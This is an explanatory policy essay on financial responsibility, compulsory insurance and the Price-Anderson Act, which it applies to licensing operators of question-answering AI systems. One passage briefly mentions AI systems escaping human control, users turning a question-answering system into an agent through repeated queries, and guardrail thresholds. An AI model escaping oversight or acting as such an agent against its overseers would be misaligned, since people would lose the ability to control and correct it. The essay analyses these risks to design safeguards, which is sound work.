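# Financial responsibility and the Price-Anderson Act as conditions on licensed operators

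## Why a licence may require proof of ability to pay

Financial responsibility is proof that an operator can pay for harm it causes. A statute or licensing body requires this proof before the activity begins, and the operator can provide it through insurance, a bond, its own assets or membership of a pool. The best-known American example is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which governs civilian nuclear power. Under the Act, a company that wants to run a large reactor must carry liability insurance and agree to share the cost of a serious accident at any other large reactor. In exchange, the Act limits the industry's liability. Congress meant the limit to reassure private investors so that they would put money into nuclear power, according to *Insurance in Safety-Critical Industries*, SWK's overview on the Effective Altruism Forum.

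Some writers on AI now treat the Act as a precedent. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel among the industries it examines, because a disaster in either field could cost more than the whole industry could pay. The comparison rests mainly on accidents and on AI systems that escape human control. It is far from obvious that a scheme designed for reactor accidents would also work for misuse, in which a customer, an insider or a thief deliberately uses the system to cause serious harm.

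### When the harm is larger than the operator

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm. Under a negligence rule, a defendant pays only if it failed to take the precautions a reasonable operator would have taken. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it caused even if it was careful. A defendant can be negligent even if it took the same precautions as its competitors. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 American case in which a court found a tugboat at fault for having no working radio receiver, although tugs commonly went without one, because a radio cost little compared with the value of the lost cargo. An AI company under a negligence rule could defend itself by showing that it screened its customers sensibly, but showing that its rivals' screening was equally poor might not be a defence.

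Both rules depend on the defendant being able to pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is deciding whether to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. The most the utility could lose in an accident is its $100 million, so it may build a plant that society would be better without, and may then spend too little on running it safely. Lawyers sometimes reserve the term "judgment-proof" for defendants with no assets, but Shavell applies it to anyone who cannot pay a court award in full, which is the more useful sense for large companies.

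Shavell (2005) gives a simple example in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. A person with $100,000 in assets takes up an activity that has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. The expected harm is $10,000, but the person's expected payment is only $1,000 (1% of $100,000), because a court cannot collect more than the person has. The remaining $9,000 of expected harm falls on other people and gives the person no financial reason to be careful.

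Some AI companies are rich enough to pay for a good deal of harm, but a large enough harm could still leave them judgment-proof. A high share price is weak evidence of ability to pay, because the price would probably collapse when the claims arrived.

Firms can also make themselves harder to collect from. *Financial Responsibility for Environmental Obligations* (2001), by James Boyd of the research institute Resources for the Future, explains that US bankruptcy law stops creditors from collecting from a failed company, and that environmental claims can disappear along with its other debts. A company can also sell its assets piecemeal and dissolve before slow-moving damage comes to light. Boyd cites an estimate by Ringleb and Wiggins that the wish to avoid liability raised the number of small US corporations by 20% between 1967 and 1980, a period in which strict liability became routine. Much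 else changed in those years, so the figure is suggestive at best. As more direct evidence, Boyd cites one study which found that the federal fund for cleaning up oil spills had recovered only 19% of its spending from the responsible parties, and an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) study of 40 medium-sized waste disposal firms, 37 of which had estimated obligations greater than their net worth.

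Regulators ask operators to prove in advance that they could pay for a disaster, because a company may have no money left after the disaster happens.

### Moral hazard

Compulsory insurance brings the operator's costs closer to the harm it risks. If the person in Shavell's example must buy $500,000 of cover, a fair premium is $5,000, compared with the $1,000 they would otherwise expect to pay. Some people will give up the activity at that price, which may be the right decision.

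Insurance also creates moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when someone else will pay for the harm. Shavell illustrates this with the same utility, now with a net worth of $200 million and a legal duty to buy a $1 billion policy. Once insured, the utility might decide against more frequent inspections or better worker training if neither would change its premium. Without the policy, it might pay for both because its own $200 million would be at risk. Requiring insurance can therefore make a plant less safe.

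An insurer that can check an operator's precautions can charge less for good ones, which gives the operator a reason to take them. Shavell notes that a physical safety device is easier to check than behaviour, such as how well a utility trains its staff. The same difficulty would probably arise with AI. An insurer could confirm that a company has a filter for dangerous questions, but would find it harder to judge whether employees act promptly on the filter's warnings.

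### What a licensing body can ask for

Boyd lists landfills, oil tankers, offshore rigs, underground fuel tanks, mines and nuclear power stations among the American operations that must show financial responsibility. The accepted forms of proof vary, most of all in who bears the loss. For reactors, the federal regulation *Types of financial protection* (eCFR) allows private liability insurance, adequate resources of the licensee's own, any other type that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approves, or a combination. EPA's *Financial Assurance Requirements for Hazardous Waste Treatment, Storage and Disposal Facilities* describes each option on the longer list for hazardous waste sites.

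| Instrument | Who pays first | Who bears the loss in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Liability insurance | The insurer, up to the policy limit | The insurer, which spreads the loss over the premiums of all its customers |
| Surety bond | The surety company, if the operator defaults | The operator, which owes the money back; the surety if the operator is insolvent |
| Letter of credit | The bank that issued it | The operator, as a debt to the bank; the bank if the operator is insolvent |
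| Trust fund | The fund | The operator, which paid in beforehand |
| Proof of own assets | The operator | The operator while it is solvent; victims or taxpayers after that |
| Corporate guarantee | The operator, then the guarantor | The guarantor, often a parent company |
| Pool or mutual | The pool, from its reserves or from fresh payments by members | All the members, including those that did nothing wrong |

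The operator bears losses above the limit of any of these, and the victims or the public bear whatever remains once the operator's assets run out.

A surety bond resembles insurance, but it is an agreement among three parties in which the surety promises the authority that the operator will meet its obligation, as the trade page *Surety bonds are an essential risk management tool* explains. The American Bar Association's *Bond Default Manual* defines suretyship as an agreement in which one party undertakes to answer for another's debts and failures. The operator remains responsible throughout, so a bond creates less moral hazard than an insurance policy. It suits an obligation of known size, such as closing a waste site, for which the owner can get a cost estimate. Nobody can give a comparable estimate for the misuse of an AI system, and a surety that doubted it would get its money back would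 presumably want collateral or decline to issue the bond.

A trust fund is the safest instrument for the public but the most expensive for the operator, who must set aside the whole sum. The cheapest and least secure option is for operators to prove that their own assets are sufficient. EPA tries to make this safer with a financial test. Under one version, the owner of a waste site needs a sound bond rating and a tangible net worth of more than $10 million and at least six times the estimated costs, and must submit new figures every year. The weakest variant is self-bonding. *Financial Assurances for Reclamation* (2017), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes it as resting on a company's "promise to pay". Among the kinds of mining and energy development that GAO reviewed, only surface coal mining allowed it.

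Pools and mutuals, which are insurers owned by their customers, put competitors' money at stake. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual, covers the cost of stabilising and decontaminating American reactor sites after an accident. The shared layer of Price-Anderson works similarly for harm to the public, except that members pay into it only after an accident. Sharing losses gives each company a reason to care how the others behave. It also spreads the cost of one company's carelessness over all of them.

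The sums required in ordinary licensing are small. EPA requires waste sites to carry at least $1 million of cover for each sudden accident, and sites that keep waste in or on the land to carry at least $3 million more for each gradual leak. Both requirements concern accidental releases, so they do not indicate what an insurer would charge to cover deliberate harm, or whether it would offer cover at all.

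### The scientific AI operator and the misuse of answers

A scientific AI operator is a company licensed to run, and sell access to, a powerful AI system that answers scientific questions. US law does not yet provide for such a licence. The idea of a system that only answers questions owes much to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a "Scientist AI" with two components. A world model generates theories that would explain observations. An inference machine then takes a question and a possible answer, and returns the probability that the answer is correct given those theories. The Scientist AI should have no preference about how the world turns out, and it carries no goal over from one question to the next.

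Bengio and colleagues designed the system to prevent a loss of human control, and they accept that it needs further measures against misuse, which they say could happen in two ways. A user could ask for harmful knowledge, such as how to design a biological weapon or propaganda to swing an election. A user could also turn the system into an agent by writing software that repeatedly asks it what an agent would do to reach some goal, carries out each answer and reports back what happened. The system's lack of goals does not protect against either kind of misuse, because the user supplies the goal. Any sufficiently capable question-answering system could be misused in these ways, even if the one they propose is never built.

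Bengio and colleagues propose a guardrail as a technical remedy. Another copy of the system estimates the probability that a question or its answer would lead to harm, and withholds the answer if the estimate exceeds a set threshold. A strict threshold turns away some legitimate customers along with the dangerous ones. The lost sales are a form of precaution, which includes everything an operator spends or gives up to make harm less likely or less severe. A company that would bear only a small part of the damage therefore has a financial reason to set the threshold too loosely. Bengio and colleagues write that technical solutions alone cannot deal with these risks, and they also ask for legislation, regulation, legal incentives and international treaties.

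Financial responsibility is one such incentive, but liability insurance pays only when the operator is legally liable, and a court might hold that only the criminal who misused the answer is to blame. Kierans and colleagues point out that nuclear operators remain liable for harm caused by third parties if the operators' security was inadequate, and argue that AI companies should likewise answer for misuse of their systems. Unless the law takes that view, or something near it, compulsory insurance for misuse would never pay out.

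### Two models: reactors and pathogens

The financial protection rules in Part 140 of Title 10 of the eCFR apply to everyone who holds or applies for a licence to operate a reactor. Uranium enrichment plants face a similar condition. Under the 2011 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, the applicant must file proof of liability insurance before the Commission issues the licence. These conditions are in addition to extensive safety and security regulation.

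The rules for dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents, take a different approach. They are arguably the closer comparison, since preventing theft and deliberate release is among their main purposes. A laboratory that wants to keep Ebola virus, the anthrax bacterium or ricin must register with the federal government under Part 73 of Title 42, which eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins* reproduces as it stood in August 2026. The Attorney General carries out a security risk assessment of each person who will have access. The laboratory must appoint a Responsible Official, write plans for security, biosafety and emergencies, and rehearse them every year. Inspectors may arrive without notice. The most dangerous agents must be kept behind at least three physical barriers, and guards or police must be able to arrive within 15 minutes unless the barriers can hold an intruder until they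 do.

Part 73 does not require a registered laboratory to carry insurance, post a bond or prove that it has assets. The financial sanction is a civil penalty, which punishes a violation but does not compensate anyone who falls ill. The regulations do not explain the omission. One possible explanation is that many of the laboratories belong to governments and universities, for which fear of bankruptcy is a less useful deterrent than it is for a power company.

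Small quantities of certain toxins are exempt from registration, but anyone who transfers them must first record who the recipient is and their legitimate need for the toxin, and must report suspicious activity to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. A company that sells scientific answers is in a similar position, and an AI licence could impose the same duties on an operator without involving an insurer.

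The case for adding a financial requirement to rules of this kind rests on two weaknesses that Shavell sees in direct regulation. First, regulation is only as good as the regulator's knowledge of which precautions to order, and that knowledge is scarce in a field as new as AI. Second, an operator that obeys every rule pays nothing for the risk that remains, so too many companies may enter the business. An insurance premium could in principle correct both weaknesses, if someone can calculate it.

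Two questions remain about borrowing from the reactor model. The first is whether compulsory insurance, bonds or shared liability would price the risk of misuse realistically, so that an operator with poor security or lax customer screening would pay noticeably more than a careful one. The second is whether a legal cap on liability would weaken an operator's reason to prevent the worst cases. The operator pays nothing extra for harm above the cap, which puts even a wealthy company in the position of Shavell's utility.

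## How the Price-Anderson Act works

The Price-Anderson Act is Section 170 of the Atomic Energy Act. OpenJurist's *42 U.S.C. § 2210* reproduces that section with its amendments up to 2024. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets the amounts of financial protection and the accepted forms of proof in Part 140 of its regulations. eCFR's *Financial Protection Requirements and Indemnity Agreements* shows Part 140 as it stood in July 2026.

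The Price-Anderson Act requires reactor operators to carry insurance and share losses from accidents. In exchange, it caps the total that the operator, its suppliers and anyone else responsible can owe for one accident, even in cases of gross negligence. These terms apply in full to reactors that can generate at least 100 megawatts of electricity, which includes every commercial reactor now running in the United States.

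### The layers of money

For the primary layer, the Act requires the most liability insurance that private insurers will sell at reasonable cost and on reasonable terms. That is now $500 million per site, under one policy that covers all the site's reactors. The amount depends on how much insurers are willing to risk, not on an estimate of the damage an accident could do. A single pool of insurance companies, American Nuclear Insurers, writes all these policies, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

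The second layer consists of retrospective premiums. Operators pay nothing into it until an accident somewhere causes more than $500 million of damage. Each operator then owes an equal share of the excess for every large reactor it is licensed to operate, up to $158.026 million per reactor for one accident and $24.714 million per reactor in any one year. With 95 reactors in the pool, this layer could provide about $15 billion.

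If claims and legal costs exceed both layers, operators owe a surcharge of up to 5% of the maximum premium, or about $7.9 million per reactor. This brings the total available to about $16.3 billion. Any compensation beyond that depends on Congress. No American accident has reached the second layer. The most expensive, at Three Mile Island in 1979, used about $71 million from the first.

NRC rules of October 2023 and January 2024 set the per-reactor amounts. Official totals differ slightly because agencies count reactors differently. The NRC's count of 95 includes Unit 1 at San Onofre in California, which has closed but remains in the pool. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Operators' Third Party Liability Amounts and Financial Security Limits* (2026) counts 94 and gives a total of $15.35 billion plus a surcharge of up to $742.7 million, or about $16.1 billion. The Congressional Research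 Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026) also counts 94 licensed reactors and mentions three closed ones that their owners plan to restart.

The cap rises by about $166 million when a large reactor joins the pool and falls by the same amount when one leaves. Reactor closures therefore lower the cap, even though an accident at one of the remaining reactors could do just as much damage as before.

In American law, the liability cap and the required cover are the same sum, apart from the surcharge. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's table shows that France and Canada also limit liability to the required security, but at much lower figures (€700 million and C$1 billion). In the same table, operators of large reactors in Germany and Japan have unlimited liability but need to show financial security of only €2.5 billion and ¥120 billion respectively, so their own assets are still at stake after the insurance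 runs out. Lawmakers could therefore require AI companies to carry insurance without also capping their liability.

### Two accidents

The table applies the layers to two invented accidents, each at a single reactor, with 95 reactors in the pool.

| Layer | Most it can pay | $5 billion accident | $40 billion accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site policy | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
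| Retrospective premiums | $15.0 billion | $4.5 billion | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge | $0.75 billion | None | $0.75 billion |
| Left to Congress | No set amount | None | $23.7 billion |
| Owed per reactor | $165.9 million | $47.4 million | $165.9 million |

In the $5 billion accident, the yearly limit splits each reactor's share into $24.7 million in the first year and $22.7 million in the second. The pool can collect at most about $2.35 billion a year. If valid claims exceed that in a year, the NRC can ask Congress to advance the money, and later premiums repay it with interest.

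The retrospective premium does not depend on how careful an operator was. The operator of the failed reactor owes $47.4 million for it, which is less than 1% of the damage, and every other operator owes the same amount for each of its own reactors. A company with ten large reactors therefore owes ten times as much, even if it was blameless. The operator of the failed reactor also loses the reactor and has to clean up the site, and the NRC requires it to carry at least $1.06 billion of separate property insurance for the cleanup.

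A $40 billion accident would exhaust every layer of coverage and leave $23.7 billion in damage unpaid, more than the $16.3 billion the whole scheme can raise. Operators would pay $24.7 million a year for each reactor, with payments continuing into a seventh year.

These sums depend on what counts as one accident. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) cites media reports that the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved releases from three reactors, caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The report puts the American liability limit for a similar event at $47.8 billion, assuming that operators would owe a full set of premiums for each of the three reactors. Defining an incident would be even harder for AI, because a thief with a stolen model could use it in many attacks over several years, and a cap per incident would mean little without a legal definition.

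### What Congress has promised

If a court finds that claims may exceed the cap, the President has 90 days to send Congress an estimate of the excess, possible sources of money and at least one plan for paying every valid claim in full. Under the Act, Congress will then "take whatever action is determined to be necessary". The Act does not set any money aside for this or specify who would provide it, and a future Congress could decide to pay less.

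The Act also leaves Congress free to tax reactor operators to pay for damages above the liability cap, which limits only what courts can award. Operators presumably give that possibility some weight, but a tax on the whole industry would again fall on careful and careless companies alike.

### Who pays when someone else is at fault

Most nuclear treaties make the operator solely and strictly liable, so victims cannot sue, for example, the company that built a faulty valve. The Department of Energy's *Price-Anderson Act Report to Congress* (2023) describes how the United States reaches a similar financial result by different means. State law still decides who is liable, so victims can sue the valve maker, but the operator's insurance pays on the valve maker's behalf. The NRC's model policy insures the operator and "any other person or organization" legally responsible for the damage.

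The drafters meant the coverage to be very wide. The example in the 1957 Senate hearings was an airline whose aircraft crashed into a reactor because the airline had neglected an engine. The scheme would cover the airline. The United States later joined the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage, which requires legal channelling, but only because the treaty contains a special clause that accepts the American arrangement.

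Channelling spares each supplier the cost of its own nuclear insurance and saves victims from working out which company to sue. It also removes much of a supplier's financial reason to be careful. A similar scheme for AI might cover the cloud company whose servers the operator rents, or a customer whose stolen password let a criminal in. Read literally, "any other person" could even include the criminal, so a law on AI misuse would need an exception that the drafters in 1957 apparently thought unnecessary.

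The Act explicitly protects a company that leases a reactor to its operator and does not control it, but it has no matching provision for lenders. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that a $40 billion plan for Japan to finance small reactors in Tennessee and Alabama had stalled because the lenders feared liability for an accident. American officials had told them they would have none but had not put this in writing, according to nuclear-news' *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (2026).

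### Proving a claim

Federal courts hear nuclear claims, but they apply the tort law of the state where the accident happened, except where that law conflicts with the Act. Victims may therefore have to prove negligence unless the NRC declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", which requires both a substantial release of radiation and substantial damage beyond the site.

The regulations set numerical thresholds for both conditions. A release is substantial if, for example, someone off the site could receive a whole-body dose of more than 20 rem (a unit of radiation dose). Damage is substantial if five people off the site die or are hospitalized within 30 days, or if off-site losses reach $5 million. Smaller totals also qualify if one person, or each of at least 50 people, suffers a large loss.

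After such a declaration, the operator cannot defend itself by showing that it was careful or that the claimant was partly to blame. It also cannot object that the claim is too old if the claimant sues within three years of when they could reasonably have discovered the injury and its cause. The operator is in effect strictly liable, though it can still dispute whether the claimant was harmed, how much, and whether radiation caused the harm.

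An AI statute could copy the waiver, but it would need a trigger that officials could measure as clearly as a radiation dose. The waiver also would not settle causation, which may be the hardest part of a misuse case. If someone releases a pathogen after asking an AI system a hundred questions, the operator will argue that the person could have learned the same things from textbooks.

If a federal district court finds that claims may exceed the cap, it takes control of the money. Insurers and operators then need its approval to pay out more than 15% of the cap, or about $2.4 billion. The NRC must propose a plan for distributing the rest, with a share for injuries that may not appear until years later. A court would have little reason to intervene in the $5 billion accident, but in the $40 billion accident, early claimants could use up the fund before anyone developed cancer if payments weren't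 restricted.

### Sabotage, theft and war

The Act excludes claims arising from an act of war, but has no exclusion for sabotage or terrorism. The Department of Energy, which runs a parallel scheme for its own contractors, cites a 1957 Senate report stating that the scheme would cover an act of sabotage unless someone could prove that it was an act of war. The NRC also states that victims can claim for incidents caused by theft or sabotage.

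The boundary between sabotage and war is less clear. The Department applies the war exclusion only to war as international law defines it. The exclusion in the NRC's model insurance policy is broader and applies to damage from war "whether or not declared", civil war, insurrection, rebellion and revolution. An insurer might cite that clause to deny a claim if saboteurs turned out to be working for a foreign government. The same dispute would be likely in AI, where state-backed hackers are among the obvious potential thieves.

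Theft also complicates coverage because the harm may occur long after the stolen material has left the site. In the Department's view, the scheme does not normally cover an incident involving material that its contractors no longer possessed, unless something the contractor did, such as packing the material badly before shipment, caused the incident. Poor security might count as such a cause, but a court would have to agree. This would be the central question in almost every case involving a stolen AI model, since the thief would do the damage elsewhere with a copy.

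The Act is a precedent for covering deliberate harm in a compulsory scheme, but a weaker one for basing the price on an operator's security, because the retrospective premium after sabotage would be the same however well the plant had been secured.

### If an operator cannot pay its share

Operators must show every year that they could pay the retrospective premium for each of their reactors. They can use a surety bond, a letter of credit, a loan arrangement or government securities in escrow. They can also file a certified financial statement showing that they could pay within three months from cash flow, reserves or both. The statement reflects the company's finances before an accident, but a serious accident could hurt every nuclear company at once, for instance if regulators ordered similar reactors to shut down.

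If an operator does not pay, the NRC may pay on its behalf and then recover the money. The payment creates a lien (a legal claim for the debt) on everything the operator owns. If the NRC concludes that the operator could repay but has not done so within 120 days, it takes steps to suspend the operator's licence for 30 days and may then terminate the licence. The NRC can also reduce an operator's yearly payments if the full amount would cause undue hardship to the operator or its electricity customers. The operator must pay the difference later, with interest.

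Under these rules the other members do not make up a defaulter's share. The federal government would bear the loss if the operator's property were worth too little to cover it. An AI pool with only a few members would depend much more on each of them. If five companies shared a loss equally and one went bankrupt, a fifth of the money would be missing, and the bankrupt company might well be the one whose system did the harm.

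### Small reactors and government contractors

Reactors below 100 megawatts do not belong to the pool. For most of them, the NRC sets the required insurance at $185 for each kilowatt of heat the reactor may produce, multiplied by a population factor between 1 and 2. The minimum is $4.5 million and the maximum is $74 million.

To find the population factor, the NRC draws a circle around the reactor, with a radius in miles equal to the square root of the reactor's thermal power in megawatts. It divides the population of each town in the circle by the square of the town's distance from the reactor and adds up the results. A total of 1,000 or less gives a factor of 1, and a total above 9,000 gives a factor of 2. A reactor with 200 megawatts of thermal power would need $37 million of insurance in open country and $74 million near a large town.

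The formula is a crude measure of how much harm an accident could do, not how likely one is, so an operator cannot reduce the requirement by running its reactor more safely.

The federal government indemnifies the operator for claims above the required insurance, meaning that it promises to pay them on the operator's behalf. It pays up to $500 million, less any amount by which the required insurance exceeds $60 million. The limit on total liability is therefore between about $501 million and $560 million. Operators pay an annual fee for this indemnity of $30 per thousand kilowatts of thermal power. The operator of the 200-megawatt reactor would pay $6,000 a year for roughly half a billion dollars of public coverage. A private insurer probably wouldn't offer that price, and the operator can learn almost nothing from it about its own risk.

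The 100-megawatt threshold applies to each reactor, so a large plant made up of small reactors can fall below it. NuScale, a reactor company, has designed a plant with up to six 77-megawatt reactors. It could generate 462 megawatts, yet it would need at most $74 million of insurance for the whole site and would owe nothing after an accident at another company's plant. A plant with six 120-megawatt reactors would have to contribute after such an accident, but the Act counts certain groups of small reactors as one. According to the Congressional Research Service, the plant would owe up to $165.9 million, compared with $995.6 million if each reactor counted separately.

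These distinctions will soon matter more. The projects listed by the Congressional Research Service in August 2026 include an 80-megawatt reactor in Texas, which would be too small to join the pool, and a 345-megawatt reactor in Wyoming, which would join it. The NRC may also change the terms. A proposed rule on very small reactors would amend Part 140, according to a schedule from the Health Physics Society (HPS, 2026).

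The Act requires the NRC to exempt nonprofit educational institutions from the insurance requirement for reactors they use in teaching. The NRC also covers their liability above $250,000, up to $500 million.

Companies that run nuclear sites for the Department of Energy get the most complete protection. The Department must indemnify them and anyone else liable for an incident, up to a cap that is currently $16.59 billion for incidents in the United States. The protection applies even to gross negligence and wilful misconduct. The Department may, but need not, require contractors to carry some insurance of their own.

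A contractor with full indemnity has little to lose from claims by the public, so the government relies on punishment instead. The Department of Energy can impose civil penalties for breaches of its nuclear safety rules, and staff and directors who break them knowingly and wilfully can face criminal charges. For nonprofit contractors, the civil penalties cannot exceed the fees they receive under the contract in the year of the violation. Unlike liability, civil penalties can apply to an unsafe practice before it hurts anyone, but their size need not reflect the harm it could cause.

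### How the design came about

The scheme originally relied far more on public money. Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Price-Anderson Act*, a draft report for the NRC, that companies in the 1950s hesitated to build reactors because one catastrophe could bring enormous claims. Under the 1957 Act, operators bought the most private insurance available, then $60 million, and the government promised up to $500 million more. This capped liability at $560 million, which is still the limit for small reactors. An amendment in 1965 reduced the government's share as private cover grew, and another in 1966 introduced the waiver of defences.

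In 1975 Congress began to move the cost to the industry by creating a retrospective premium of $2 million to $5 million per reactor. As the pool of premiums grew, it replaced the federal indemnity for large reactors, and the liability cap rose with it.

An environmental group and people who lived near two planned power stations challenged the cap's constitutionality in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), which OpenJurist lists as the leading case on this part of the law. They argued that the $560 million cap could deprive them of compensation without due process. A federal trial judge agreed, and also found that the cap encouraged irresponsibility about safety.

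The Supreme Court reversed the decision. It held that limiting liability was a rational way to encourage private companies to build reactors. It also found that victims got a fair substitute for an ordinary lawsuit, because they had an assured fund, fewer defences to overcome and a commitment from Congress to act if damages exceeded the cap. On safety, the Court reasoned that the cap did not weaken the licensing process, and that a utility would lose heavily in a serious accident.

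The last of these arguments is much weaker for scientific AI. A bad reactor accident destroys the operator's reactor, whereas misuse of an AI system leaves the system in working order. The company might lose customers or its licence, but those losses depend on how customers and regulators respond.

Congress raised the maximum retrospective premium to $63 million per reactor in 1988 and told the NRC to adjust it for inflation. It also added the surcharge, made indemnity for Energy Department contractors compulsory and introduced the civil penalties. The same amendments deleted a sentence that had briefly allowed the NRC to charge some reactors less because of their size, location or "other factors pertaining to the hazard". The law has not allowed retrospective premiums to vary with risk since then.

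In 2005 Congress raised the maximum again, to $95.8 million, and added the rule that counts groups of small reactors as one. The pool then had 103 reactors and the cap was about $10.7 billion, according to *Senate Report 109-99*. The pool has since shrunk, so the cap's rise to $16.3 billion has come from inflation adjustments and a larger site policy.

In 2021 the NRC advised Congress to extend the Act by 10 years instead of the usual 20, mainly because new kinds of reactor were arriving, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021). In 2024 Congress extended it by 40 years, to the end of 2065. Congress also raised the cover for Energy Department contractors working abroad from $500 million to $2 billion, according to Morgan Lewis' *Congress Gives 40-Year Extension for Price-Anderson Nuclear Liability Framework* (2024). The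 next full report on whether the scheme is still needed is due by the end of 2061. Reactors licensed before the Act expires keep their protection for as long as they run.

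## What economic theory predicts

Price-Anderson charges careful and careless operators the same retrospective premium and caps their combined liability. Economists predict how such terms affect precautions using a simple model, in which an operator weighs the cost of each precaution against the payments that precaution would prevent, and ignores any harm that others will pay for.

### The operator's choice

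In Shavell's version of the model, the operator chooses the level of precaution that makes this sum as small as possible:

x + p(x) × min(y, h)

Here x is what the operator spends on precaution, p(x) is the chance of a disaster at that level of spending, h is the harm the disaster would do, and y is the operator's assets. The expression min(y, h) means the smaller of the assets and the harm.

Society bears the whole harm, so the best level of precaution for it minimises x + p(x) × h, the sum of spending on precaution and expected harm. At that level, the last dollar spent on precaution prevents one dollar of expected harm. Shavell proves that an operator with assets smaller than the harm spends too little on precaution, and that the shortfall grows as its assets shrink.

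Suppose a criminal could use a scientific AI system to cause $10 billion of harm. Suppose also that the operator can either do nothing to prevent this, spend $2 million a year on screening customers, or spend $5 million a year on screening and better security against theft.

| Yearly spending on precaution | Yearly chance of the disaster | Expected harm per year | Total cost to society per year |
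|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 | $10 million | $10 million |
| $2 million | 1 in 2,000 | $5 million | $7 million |
| $5 million | 1 in 10,000 | $1 million | $6 million |

The $5 million option is best for society, but the operator's choice depends on how much of the harm it pays for. The next table shows the operator's yearly cost (precaution plus expected damages or premium) under four arrangements, assuming strict liability and premiums equal to the insurer's expected payouts.

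| Arrangement | No precaution | $2 million option | $5 million option | Operator's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability and enough assets to pay | $10.0 million | $7.0 million | $6.0 million | $5 million |
| Assets of $1 billion, no insurance | $1.0 million | $2.5 million | $5.1 million | None |
| $5 billion cap, full cover, risk-based premium | $5.0 million | $4.5 million | $5.5 million | $2 million |
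| $5 billion cap, full cover, premium that ignores precaution | $5.0 million | $7.0 million | $10.0 million | None |

With assets of $1 billion, the operator saves at most $0.9 million a year in expected damages by taking every precaution, so it takes none. Under the cap with a risk-based premium, the $2 million option is worth taking because it cuts the premium from $5 million to $2.5 million. The $5 million option would cost another $3 million and save only another $2 million. If the insurer cannot observe the operator's precautions, it expects none and charges $5 million regardless, so the operator recovers nothing it spends on safety.

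In this example, the operator's choice depends on the amount it has at stake, which is its own possible payment plus any cover it buys at a risk-based price. Below $4 billion it does nothing, between $4 billion and $7.5 billion it takes the $2 million option, and above $7.5 billion it takes the $5 million option. The choice changes in steps because there are only three options. In Shavell's model, precaution varies smoothly, and every shortfall in the amount at stake reduces it a little.

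The model also covers whether to sell the product at all. Suppose access to the system earns $3 million a year before any of these costs. The operator with $1 billion would keep selling it, although the expected harm is $10 million a year. Under either of the insured arrangements, it would withdraw the product because the cheapest option costs at least $4.5 million. A premium that ignores precaution can therefore drive out products that are not worth their risk, even though it removes the reason to make the remaining ones safer.

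Regulators could instead require operators to hold assets of their own. This creates no moral hazard, but in the example an operator would need more than $7.5 billion, and the rule would exclude smaller companies whose products were worth the risk. Shavell finds that the best insurance requirement is better than the best asset requirement if insurers can observe operators' precautions, and that either can be better if insurers cannot.

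The model takes the operator's assets as fixed, but owners have some control over them. In *Strategic Judgment Proofing*, Che and Spier analyse a company that borrows from lenders who are repaid before accident victims in a bankruptcy, and conclude that it will take on more of this debt than is good for society. If a company with $8 billion borrowed $5 billion against its assets and paid it out to shareholders, it would have only $3 billion to lose. In the example, it would then drop from the $5 million option to none.

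Owners may also have more to lose than the company's present assets, because a disaster that bankrupts the company also ends its future profits. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) cites a model by Evans and Gilpatric in which the prospect of this loss can push precaution above the efficient level. The model predicts the opposite for a company that is more likely to fail from poor sales than from a lawsuit, because such a company cuts safety spending to survive the year. Which case applies to an AI company probably depends on how much competition it faces.

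Finally, the operator may misjudge the risk. If it believes every probability in the example is a tenth of its true value, it will take no precaution even under full liability, just as if it had only a tenth of the assets it needed. Trout thinks this is likely in AI, because the company willing to build the most powerful system fastest is probably the one that most underestimates the danger. An insurer with a more realistic estimate would correct the mistake by charging for the risk. This is a reason to require insurance even from companies that could pay for the harm themselves.

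### Whether a cap weakens precaution

In the example, the $5 billion cap works better than no insurance for the company with $1 billion because it comes with a policy that raises the amount at stake from $1 billion to $5 billion. The operator switches from no precaution to the $2 million option, and the total cost to society falls from $10 million to $7 million a year. Society could save another $1 million a year, but the operator doesn't take the further precaution needed because neither it nor its insurer pays for harm above $5 billion.

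Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, defends liability caps for AI developers, arguing that they need not encourage carelessness because bankruptcy already limits what a company can lose. A cap set well above the company's likely assets, with compulsory insurance up to the cap, puts more money at stake than unlimited liability without insurance.

The argument holds for a company with assets below the cap, although the improvement comes from the insurance rather than the cap. It fails for a company with assets above the cap. The table shows what an operator with $8 billion in assets would choose in the same example, first with no insurance and then with a compulsory $5 billion policy under two kinds of pricing.

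| Insurance | No legal cap | $5 billion cap |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5 million option | $2 million option |
| $5 billion policy, risk-based premium | $5 million option | $2 million option |
| $5 billion policy, premium that ignores precaution | $2 million option | None |

The cap lowers precaution in every row. Without a cap, the operator would owe $5 billion of its own money after the policy paid, so it has a reason to be careful even if the insurer ignores its precautions. With a cap equal to the policy, the operator loses nothing in the disaster and responds only to the premium. The company also survives, so its owners do not risk losing future profits. If the premium does not reflect precaution, almost nothing in the model encourages it.

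A cap is therefore more harmful the worse insurers are at pricing precaution. This is a problem for arguments to cap AI liability, since proponents often justify caps by the uncertainty of the risk, and uncertain risks are harder to price.

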